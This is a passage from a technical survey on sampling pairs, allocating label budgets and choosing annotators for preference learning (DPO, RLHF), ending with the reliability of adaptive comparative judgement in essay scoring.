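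where $\sigma'(m)=\sigma(m)[1-\sigma(m)]$ is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO on ordinary pairs gives too little weight to pairs with large margins. Sampling each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope would correct this, and the inverse has a convenient form:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(m)}=2+e^{m}+e^{-m}$$

Ordinary pairs supply the 2. Drawing $y_1$ from $\pi^+$ and $y_2$ from $\pi^-$ multiplies the pair's usual probability by $e^m$, up to a constant, and drawing them the other way round multiplies it by $e^{-m}$. With the right mixture, Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the DPO loss $\mathcal{L}$ satisfies

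$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-c\,\nabla J+\text{second-order error}$$

where $J$ is the penalised objective with the true reward and $c$ is a positive constant. Minimising the loss then moves the policy almost exactly in the direction that raises the true objective fastest.

The exact mixture depends on normalising constants that take a lot of computation, so the practical version sets them to 1, which gives the half-and-half split. The linear approximation is also poor when the policy's margin is far from the true gap. For a true gap of 3 and a margin of zero, it gives a push of 0.75, but the actual push is 0.45.

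Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with prompts from HH-RLHF and $\beta=0.1$. An eight-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels in place of an annotator and was also used to score the results. They compared methods in the second round of iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of labels before each round of training. In the first round, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling.

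| Source of the two responses | Reward | KL from the reference | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Current policy and reference policy, with a modified loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, and Feng and colleagues report a saving of over 40% in labels and computation. In this setting, however, the developer buys all of a round's labels before training on them, so saving on labels would require knowing in advance to buy fewer. When Feng and colleagues instead collected labels at every training step, PILAF ended with almost the same reward as ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96) but a much smaller KL divergence (15.4 against 21.5).

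The PILAF paper also reports a test that started from a policy overfitted to a fixed dataset. Ordinary sampling quickly moved the policy away from the reference policy with diminishing gains in reward, while PILAF eventually reached a higher reward at a much lower KL divergence. The paper suggests that PILAF's altered policies helped the model leave a poor region, but the experiment does not show whether its responses became more varied.

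### Faster convergence, but of what?

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar design by studying how fast the implicit margins approach the true gaps. Their starting point is a fixed list of responses, and they compare uniformly random pairs with a mixture of uniform pairs and pairs tilted by the implicit reward, as in PILAF. After $T$ updates, they prove that the largest error is at most

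$$0.588^{\,T}\ \text{(uniform)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.611^{\,2^T-1}\ \text{(mixed)}$$

Guaranteeing an error below one in a million takes 27 updates with uniform pairs and 5 with the mixture. The paper also gives an example with three responses in which uniform pairs really do converge at a slower type of rate.

These rates do not measure how many labels the mixture saves. The proof assumes exact gradients, which contain the true preference probability for every pair, as if the developer had unlimited labels. It also assumes that each response has its own adjustable parameter, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that training starts from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues show that with noisy gradients, a version of the mixture gets within a small multiple of the noise, but they leave open how well uniform pairs would do.

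The paper's experiments on real language models use a stronger tilt than PILAF. Some pairs come from the current policy. In the rest, one response comes from a policy proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the trained policy beat the reference on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% when all pairs came from the current policy and 73.3% when they came from the reference policy. On a second dataset, the lead over pairs from the current policy was 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. The reported improvement of over 7.4% is relative to pairs from the reference policy, and most of it comes from using up-to-date responses. The annotator was again a reward model, and it supplied preference probabilities instead of single choices, so the policy was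 never trained on noisy labels.

### Pairing the current policy with the reference policy

A simpler way to get two different responses is to take one from the current policy and one from the reference policy, which has not narrowed. In the four-response example this helps much more than a tilt:

| How the two responses are drawn | Identical | Different, and neither is A |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 82% | 0.5% |
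| $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ from PILAF | 81% | 0.5% |
| The two tilted policies of Shi and colleagues | 70% | 0.4% |
| Both at a temperature of 2 | 47% | 7.4% |
| Current policy and reference policy | 39% | 3.4% |

PILAF barely changes anything here because no implicit margin in the example exceeds 0.31. Long responses can have much larger margins, which would make the tilt stronger. Still, PILAF corrects how DPO weights its pairs and does not stop a policy from repeating itself.

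Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that pairing responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy is enough to learn efficiently. Much of the earlier theory added an exploration bonus to the training objective. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such bonuses encourage more diverse and higher-reward responses but can require a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues omit the bonus and, after each label, fit the reward model and adopt the policy that would be best if that model were correct. The total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ labels then grows only in proportion to $\log T$.

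If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ keeps the best policy's probability for any response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. The reference policy therefore has some chance of producing any response that the best policy would use, so sampling from it provides enough exploration by itself.

A good response could be $e^{1/\beta}$ times rarer under the reference policy than under the best one, and the bound on the shortfall contains the same factor. It is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues' simulations used six possible responses and $\beta=1$, where the factor is only 2.7. In those simulations, the simple method did almost as well as methods with a bonus, though its total shortfall was slightly larger.

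Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how badly algorithms with an exploration bonus can perform when the factor is large. In their first example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. If the good response doesn't come up early, the bonus makes the policy try the two bad ones, because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. But both responses in each pair come from that policy, so the bad ones are compared only with each other and the uncertainty remains. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best for about $\tfrac12e^{1/\beta}$ rounds, which is 11,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

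Taking the second response from the reference policy avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a hopeless answer, and the two remaining responses are good and excellent. As in the earlier example with three such responses, comparisons with the hopeless one barely distinguish the other two. Li and Yan prove that this can also stall learning for a very long time. These results do not contradict Wu and colleagues, whose guarantee includes the same exponential factor.

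Pairing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy has had mixed results. It gave the lowest reward in both of Feng and colleagues' experiments, although it kept the KL low in the iterative one. In Shi and colleagues' second dataset, it was ahead of ordinary pairs after two rounds (80.3% to 77.5%) but behind after three (82.1% to 83.5%). We would expect this reversal if the reference policy's responses become less useful for comparison as the current policy improves.

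### Older checkpoints and other models

Li and Yan propose drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy, so that both sources improve as training proceeds. They prove that the total shortfall then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for small $\beta$, with no exponential factor. The proof covers a fixed list of responses, and the method keeps a form of exploration bonus. If training has already narrowed the policy, the previous round's version may be nearly as narrow, so the variety has to come from the bonus.

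*DIVE* (2025) keeps the responses from every earlier round in one pool, along with a larger number of new ones. It was designed for models that train on their own answers, but the idea also applies when humans provide the labels. Reusing old responses requires no further generation.

Other models can offer more variety than any checkpoint. Melikidze and colleagues' experiments with 30 models, described in the last section, depended on this variety. Whether variety helps seems to depend on the stage of training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared two sets of responses for training the model Zephyr, neither written by Zephyr itself. One was more varied, and the other, from a Llama model, was of higher quality. The varied set worked better early on, when the policy was still learning what people prefer in general. The paper argues that the aim later shifts to finding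 high-quality responses.

The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a policy's own responses help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It recommends simply mixing the policy's own responses with those from other sources.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that when a stronger model always writes the preferred response and the current policy writes the rejected one, DPO's gradient is nearly that of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The policy can become about as good as those responses, but if they are mediocre, generating new rejected ones adds little.

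### Coverage and relevance

Each of these sources trades relevance for coverage. Coverage measures how well the compared responses represent what other policies might say. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it as the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses, where $\mu$ is the source of the responses and $\pi$ the policy to be covered. Smaller is better. In the four-response example, covering a policy that always answers D gives a ratio of 10 if the responses come from the reference policy and 100 if they come from the narrowed one.

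Song and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed dataset is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs data covering only the policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because it samples from the policy during training and can enforce the KL penalty directly. They also improved DPO by adding fresh, unlabelled responses, used only to measure the KL penalty. This requires no extra labels, but it doesn't show which of the new responses people prefer.

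The case for relevance comes from a result in Shi and colleagues' paper. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi}\big[g(y,y')-m(y,y')\big]$$

The current policy falls short of the best policy by at most the average error in the implicit margin on pairs with one response from each. Errors on responses that neither policy would write don't add to this shortfall. For this kind of reason, Singhal and colleagues generate all their candidate responses with the latest policy.

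For the question about red wine on a carpet, an early checkpoint might recommend bleach, and nearly everyone would prefer the current policy's answer. That label is about harmful advice, which the current policy no longer gives. If the current policy's answers now differ mainly in how much they explain, hundreds of such labels would not make the reward model better at choosing among them. In the linear model, the feature difference $z$ for such a pair points in a direction along which the current responses hardly vary.

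But the inequality also shows why the policy's own responses are not enough, since one response in each pair should come from the best policy, which nobody has. If the narrowed policy has dropped a good kind of answer, comparing its remaining answers cannot bring it back. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) draws half the responses from the current policy and half from a G-optimal design. Computing that design requires a list of all possible responses and their features, so for real text a developer would have to use some other varied source of responses. Including a fixed share of outside responses seems a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments shows how large that share should be late in training.

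### Comparing responses to different prompts

The developer can also keep the policy's own responses and pair them differently. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes showing the annotator two prompts, each with one response, and asking which response is better for its prompt. A reward model scores a prompt and response together, so it can learn from such a label as it does from an ordinary one.

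Suppose that the rewards of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that the average reward varies between prompts with standard deviation $\tau$. The average reward gap is then

$$1.13\,s\ \text{(same prompt)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.13\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}\ \text{(different prompts)}$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, the gaps are 0.56 within a prompt and 1.26 between prompts. If narrowing reduces $s$ to 0.1, they fall to 0.11 and 1.13, so comparisons within a prompt become close to coin tosses while comparisons between prompts hardly change. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, annotators label more pairs correctly when the prompts differ.

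In their experiments, with 40,000 labels and six language models, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better than those trained on same-prompt pairs at picking the best of 500 responses to a new prompt. The benefit was greatest when responses to the same prompt were alike. To simulate this, they scored ten responses per prompt and kept the two with the middle scores. Same-prompt comparisons of these responses often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt comparisons worked well. When they kept the best and worst of the ten instead, the advantage shrank. The score gaps in randomly chosen pairs were about as small as those in the middle pairs, so same-prompt responses may often be too alike even before the policy has narrowed much.

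In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen and colleagues found that cross-prompt pairs, in which the two responses answer different prompts, made labelling more efficient in most cases for all eight selection methods. The method that picks the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gained the most, probably because responses with equal scores are often near-copies when they answer the same prompt but seldom otherwise. The algorithms chose from 20,000 pairs either way, so the benefit did not come from having more candidates.

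Much of the wider gap may not be useful. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the policy's choices, but cross-prompt labels depend on that amount. Differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in the gap when $s=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, and 99% when $s=0.1$. These labels help only because the reward model applies what it learns about quality on one prompt to others. Standard DPO cannot use them because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

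The more practical objection is that people may be unable to compare responses to different prompts, such as a decent sonnet and a correct but dull explanation of income tax. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the reward gap, whether or not the prompts match. If judging across prompts were more than 2.2 times as noisy as judging within one prompt, the advantage in accuracy would disappear at $s=0.5$, though at $s=0.1$ it would remain up to ten times the noise. Both experiments used reward models as annotators. A reward model can score both the sonnet and the tax explanation, but if it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, those labels didn't determine how the two scores should compare.

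## How should a fixed budget be divided over rounds, prompts and repeat labels?

A developer with a way to pick pairs still has to decide when to buy the labels, which prompts to use them on, and whether to label any pair twice.

### Early or late

Labels bought in the first round improve the policy that generates all later responses, which is a reason to spend early. But early labels may correct mistakes that the policy would have stopped making anyway, whereas labels bought in the last round apply to responses that the nearly finished policy gives.

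Yang and colleagues, whose small-margin rule came up earlier, divided 30,000 prompts over three rounds of DPO in three ways. They measured how often the final policy beat GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2:

| Prompts in each round | Win rate according to the labelling model | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 each time | 19.57% | 13.11% |
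| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The paper recommends the falling schedule, but the evidence for it is weak. Equal rounds scored slightly higher when the labelling model was the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 13% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and the largest difference in the table is 1.4 points. The policy had also trained on comparisons before the first round, so every schedule included some early labelling. At most, the results suggest not leaving half the budget until the end.

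Newer budget experiments mostly test how to split money between example answers and comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) recommends spending more on comparisons after a small initial set of examples. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) finds that the exact split matters less as examples become more expensive relative to comparisons. Neither result shows how to divide comparisons between rounds.

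There is some newer theory on rounds, and it favours spending at both ends. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the current policy writes all the responses, and $r$ is the distance between its parameters and those of the best policy. The number of labels needed to halve that distance is proportional to

$$\frac{C(r)}{r^2}$$

where $C(r)$ measures how poorly a policy at distance $r$ covers the best policy's responses. It can be as large as $e^{2r}$, which gives these relative costs:

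| Distance before the round | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to halve it | 186 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 26 | 82 |

A policy far from the best one rarely generates the responses that matter, so the first batch needs to be large. Close to the target, sampling noise is the main obstacle, and each halving of the remaining distance takes up to four times as many labels. The paper therefore suggests a large first batch, then shrinking ones, then one large batch at the end, though Yang and colleagues did not try this schedule.

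The proof assumes a linear reward and the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the best policy's responses still vary in every feature, and the number of labels needed for the guarantee is inversely proportional to the smallest of these variances. If the policy is converging on a narrow range of responses, labeling a large final batch of them may provide very little information.

### Choosing the prompts

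Developers usually draw prompts at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and the pair together. Their method, APO, is one of those that Lin and colleagues used for comparison. It scores each pair by the uncertainty of its predicted gap:

$$b=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_s \hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)\,z_sz_s^\top$$

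The sum covers the labels collected so far. APO finds the highest-scoring pair for each prompt, labels the pair with the highest score overall, refits the reward model and repeats.

For a linear reward with $d$ features, Das and colleagues prove that after $T$ labels the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt is, with high probability, at most of order

$$d\,\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

ignoring logarithms and the size of the weights. Here $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, about 22 if gaps run up to 3 and 150 if they run up to 5. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes four times as many labels.

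They also construct a case where random prompts fail. Suppose the two responses differ in a single feature on all but one of 10,000 prompts. On the odd prompt, the better response is slightly worse on that feature and much better on another. A developer who labels 100 random prompts will probably never see the odd one. The reward model then puts all its weight on the first feature and, with a probability of about 98%, picks the wrong response to the odd prompt, losing 9.2 in reward. APO would select the odd prompt for labeling by its second query, because no other prompt reveals the second feature.

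The example depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. The mistake lowers the average reward over all 10,000 prompts by less than 0.001, though it could still matter if the worst prompt is about drug doses.

In their experiments, Das and colleagues used a simpler version that leaves out $p(1-p)$ and chooses from existing pairs. On film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of the data that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a policy trained on APO's choices beat one trained on random choices 60% of the time. However, they had raised the share of close pairs in the dialogue training set to 56%, from 43% in the source data, and they say random selection is more likely to do badly in such a setting. Models supplied the labels in both tests.

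Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts without considering earlier labels. They sample five responses to a prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and calculate how far the predicted preferences are from an even split:

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(g)-\tfrac12)^2\big]$$

where $g$ is the gap between two sampled responses. This preference variance ranges from 0 to 0.25. It is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same answer every time, and high for "How to hack a computer?", where some responses comply and others refuse.

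Preference variance has a simple justification, because it equals DPO's average squared push when every implicit margin is zero. The average push on a pair is then $\sigma(g)-\tfrac12$, as calculated earlier. The paper's theorem is less convincing. It bounds the size of a prompt's DPO update by the cube root of the variance under the policy's implicit rewards. As stated, the bound cannot hold at the first step of ordinary DPO training, because that variance is zero for every prompt but the labels still move the policy. A second version adds error terms, but these can easily exceed 0.25.

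Guo, Li and colleagues trained policies on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half and the half with the lowest. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
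| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The method consistently beats random prompts, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. In a separate test, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. GPT-4 supplied those labels, although the paper calls them human. The method needs a decent reward model before the developer buys any labels, so it suits a developer adding to old data better than one starting from nothing.

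### What happens to the mix of prompts

Both rules move labels away from prompts whose responses have converged, because nearly identical responses score close to zero under both. When two responses are different but nearly tied, APO may still select them for labelling, while preference variance does not.

Suppose half of a developer's prompts are factual questions with settled answers, 30% ask for advice and 20% are requests the model might refuse. If preference variance is lowest for the factual questions, keeping only the half of prompts with the highest variance removes all the factual questions and doubles the share of requests the model might refuse to 40%. The reward model then learns from a mix of prompts quite unlike what users ask.

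Some of this is intended, but a model can settle on a wrong answer. If all sixteen responses repeat the same false claim, both rules give the prompt a low score and the developer never finds out. BAL-PM's bonus for unfamiliar prompts does not help if the false claim is about a common topic. The developer should therefore reserve some labels for randomly chosen prompts and include a response from another source when labelling them. An annotator can't correct a false claim by choosing between two responses that both make it.

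### Three labels on one pair

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the better response. One label is right 60% of the time and a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, so paying for two more labels improves accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points.

A majority vote also throws information away, because it treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous vote. The last column shows how much of the three labels' Fisher information about the reward gap is left:

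| One label is right | Majority of three is right | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 74% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 60% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 32% |

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that taking the majority vote is nonetheless standard. It also trains reward models on every annotator's label as a separate example, which keeps all the information. Three labels on one pair then carry as much total information as one label on each of three equally informative pairs, but all of it is about the same combination of features.

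A short calculation shows why new pairs are usually better. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer explanation. The share varies between prompts with variance $\tau^2$, and a single label has noise with variance $s^2$. With $N$ labels, $k$ on each prompt, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{k\tau^2+s^2}{N}$$

which is smallest when $k=1$. Repeats make sense only if a new pair has a cost of its own. If preparing a pair costs $c$ and a label costs $l$, the best number of labels per pair is

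$$k^*=\frac{s}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c}{l}}$$

If the average share is 60% and varies by 15 points between prompts, $k^*$ is about $3.1\sqrt{c/l}$. One label per pair is then best if a label costs fifty times as much as generating the two responses. If an expert has to write each prompt, at the same cost as a label, about three labels are best. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sampling responses for policy training. At equal cost, its error bound is lowest with one response to each of many prompts.

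More varied responses can improve label accuracy as much as extra labels can. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators who label 67.5% of pairs correctly would reach 77.8% if the variance of response quality were four times as large. Three votes per pair would raise accuracy from 67.5% to at most 75%.

Repeat labels are useful when the developer needs to know about the labels themselves. With only one label per pair, the developer can't tell a careless annotator from a divided population or check whether a test set is reliable, so it is probably worth collecting several labels each for a few hundred pairs. For training, Geng and colleagues' relabelling test suggests that correcting the labels on wide-gap pairs is a poor use of money.

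### Choosing the annotator

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the annotator together with the pair. Each annotator has a reliability $b$ for each type of prompt and prefers the better response with probability $p=\sigma(b\,g)$. The information in a label becomes

$$b^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

One algorithm picks, at each step, the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the total information matrix. With many labels, this provably approaches the D-optimal design, which is at least as good as choosing only the pairs or only the annotators.

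They also prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. The factor in front of $zz^\top$ shows why:

| Reward gap | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ | $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The most reliable annotators should get the close pairs. The careful annotator's label on the close pair gives more information than three labels from ordinary annotators. On the wide pair, the careful annotator picks the better response 99.8% of the time, which confirms the order but reveals little about the size of the gap.

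Liu and colleagues' conclusion that law questions should not go only to lawyers doesn't really follow, because their model assumes that everyone shares the same reward and differs only in noise. This makes a layperson's mistakes random, but a real layperson may consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, and more such labels would make the reward model worse. The main theory also treats each annotator's reliability as known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from earlier labels.

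### Sending some pairs to an AI judge

*Balancing the Budget* puts the price of a human preference label at 67 US cents and the price of a GPT-4o label, in early 2025, at 0.11 cents. At those prices, one human label costs as much as about 600 GPT-4o labels.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, split the work between a model and a more reliable judge, which they call the oracle. Each round goes as follows:

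1. The policy answers each problem eight times. The most common answer becomes the preferred response and the least common one the rejected response.
2. If the most common answer has too few votes, the pair becomes a candidate for the oracle, with the least consistent pairs first.
3. Pairs with a clear winner also go to the oracle if the problem is unlike those where it has already confirmed the policy's choice.
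4. The policy trains on 300 oracle labels, its own labels for the remaining clear cases, and new problems that it writes itself.

Step 3 looks for answers that are consistent but wrong. In the last round with Llama 3 8B, 83% to 87% of the pairs it flagged were in the wrong order.

With CoAct, Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds, compared with 34.6% for random selection and 39.4% for the best rival method. Most of the advantage came from the free labels and new problems. With oracle labels alone, CoAct reached 36.4% and trailed the best rival on all three sets of problems. On competition mathematics, CoAct was behind every rival after the first round, when the policy's own answers were still very unreliable.

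The oracle was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about human labels. The method also needs problems whose final answers can be counted. Consistency rises as a policy's outputs become less varied, whether or not its answers improve. Consistency tracked accuracy closely here, but it may not on questions of taste.

Xu and colleagues also prove a result about mixing the two kinds of label. If the AI's labels are wrong at random with probability $\epsilon$, adding $N_{\text{AI}}$ of them to $N_o$ correct ones reduces the policy's shortfall by a factor of at least

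$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{\text{AI}}\,(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

An AI label with a 20% error rate therefore counts as 0.36 of a correct one. Adding 3,000 of them to 300 oracle labels would cut the shortfall by a factor of 2.1. At the prices above, even a judge that is wrong 40% of the time gives the equivalent of 24 correct labels for the price of one human label. If errors were random, there would be hardly any reason to pay people. The reason to use human labels is that an AI judge makes some errors consistently, which the formula leaves out.

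Careful checking seems to matter more than volume. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to its initial set barely improved the reward model. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process that built on their work handled tens of millions.

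### Labels that take longer

Counting labels treats them all as equally expensive. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, and each pair cost 10 to 70 cents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for differences in difficulty between pairs.

Close pairs probably take longer to judge, as do long responses, though neither paper measures this. If so, selection cuts spending by a smaller proportion than it cuts labels. BAL-PM's one-third reduction in labels on Reddit summaries, for example, would save no money if its pairs took one and a half times as long to judge. A developer who pays by the hour should rank pairs by expected information per hour of labelling. This favours short responses, so it would be wise to rank pairs only against others of similar length.

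### When to stop or move on

These results suggest a rule for each round:

1. Spend about a tenth of the labels on random prompts and random pairs, and keep these labels out of training.
2. Spend the rest where the expected information per minute of labelling is highest, with no more than one label per pair.
3. If a prompt scores low because its responses are near-copies, get responses from another source before buying more labels on it. If it scores low because the reward models agree on a clear winner, move its labels elsewhere.
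4. Stop when, for two rounds in a row, neither the reward model's accuracy on new random labels nor the policy's win rate over its predecessor has improved by more than the margin of error.

Optimal design supports the second step, at least for linear rewards. Some evidence also supports stopping before the budget runs out. *RLTHF* (2025), which sends selected samples to people over several rounds, reports that its reward model sometimes matches full human annotation with part of the budget unspent. The sign to stop is that the samples selected for labelling no longer show distinct preferences.

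The random labels are needed because near-copies would produce the same sign even if the reward model had learned nothing. These labels give only a rough check. With 400 of them and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so a developer with a small budget could easily stop too early. Nobody has tested the rule as a whole, and the one-tenth share is a guess.

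## Can results from adaptively chosen comparisons be trusted?

Adaptive selection uses each label twice, once to fit the scores and again to choose the next pairs, so an early fluke can distort both. Even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the fitted scores can be too far apart, and the usual measures of reliability can be much too high. The best evidence comes from schools, where examiners have scored students' work by comparison for years.

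### Essays scored by comparison

In comparative judgement, examiners say which of two pieces of work is better, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece. Adaptive comparative judgement saves labels by pairing pieces whose current scores are close. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the original software. It pairs pieces at random in the first round and by number of wins in the next three, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it refits the scores every round and tries to pair pieces whose scores differ by about 0.67, so that the better piece should win about two-thirds of the time. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios this way. They covered less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the software reported a reliability of 0.95.

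This figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), an estimate of how much of the variation in the fitted scores reflects real differences in quality:

$$\text{SSR}=\frac{S^2-M}{S^2}$$

Here $S$ is the standard deviation of the fitted scores and $M$ is the average of their squared standard errors. Researchers usually accept SSR values above 0.7 and regard values above 0.9 as very high. The SSR rises when the errors shrink, but also when the scores spread out for any other reason. With a typical standard error of 0.8, the SSR is 0.72 when $S$ is 1.52 and 0.97 when $S$ is 4.65.

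Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, suspected that adaptive pairing was causing such a spread. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which adaptive pairing substantially inflated the SSR. Even random judgements could produce values above 0.8, when the correct value was zero.

The method's designer, Alastair Pollitt, objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and a colleague collected real judgements. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes the data. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs from 150 English essays by 16-year-olds, with about 14 comparisons per essay. They also compared almost every pair among 20 of the essays. Another group judged random pairs from all 150, with about 13 comparisons per essay.

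*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive study. The complete comparisons among the subset gave 0.82, which would mean that error accounted for 18% of the variation rather than 3%. The random pairs gave 0.70, yet their scores agreed slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one by the same student. Adaptive pairing may still have been somewhat more precise than random pairing, but different examiners judged the adaptive and random pairs, so it is hard to be sure.

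*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) recalculated the SSR for a larger collection of 101 sets of judgements and found a similar pattern. The 19 adaptive sessions averaged 0.92, and 32 non-adaptive sessions with similar numbers of comparisons averaged 0.85. These sessions covered different materials, so inflation may not explain the whole difference.

### How a lucky win spreads the scores

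Suppose four essays, A, B, C and D, are equally good. In the first round, A happens to beat B, and C happens to beat D. An adaptive rule then pairs the essays with equal scores, A with C and B with D. It compares each pair 36 times, and both pairs split 18–18.

These 72 labels are good evidence that A is as good as C and B as good as D. But they contain no information about the gap between the two opening winners and the two opening losers. Its estimate still depends only on the first two results, which both went the same way, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Adding half a win to each side, a common kind of fix, gives odds of 2.5 to 0.5 and a gap of $\log 5$, or 1.61. If the developer had divided the 72 labels equally among all six pairs, 48 of them would have compared an opening winner with an opening loser. If those 48 split evenly, the total including the first two results would be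 26–24, and the fitted gap would be only 0.08.

The SSR does not reveal the problem. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) calculates an essay's standard error from the total Fisher information in its comparisons, as if its opponents' scores were known. In the adaptive version of the example, this gives a standard error of 0.33 and an SSR of 0.83 for four identical essays. If the standard errors allowed for uncertainty in the opponents' scores, the SSR would be 0.03.

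Real pairing rules would mix the two groups more. If A beat C and B beat D in the second round, B and C would have one win each and could meet next. This mixing weakens the effect, but an adaptive rule still collects fewer of the comparisons that could contradict an early fluke. Strong essays are also more likely to benefit from these flukes. In Hamilton and Tawn's simulations, strong essays' scores were too high on average, and weak essays' scores were too low.

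The fitting method itself treats adaptive and random data alike. Hamilton and Tawn show that the probability of all the results is

$$\prod_{i,j}p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}\;\times\;\prod_{r}P(\text{pairs in round }r\mid\text{earlier results})$$

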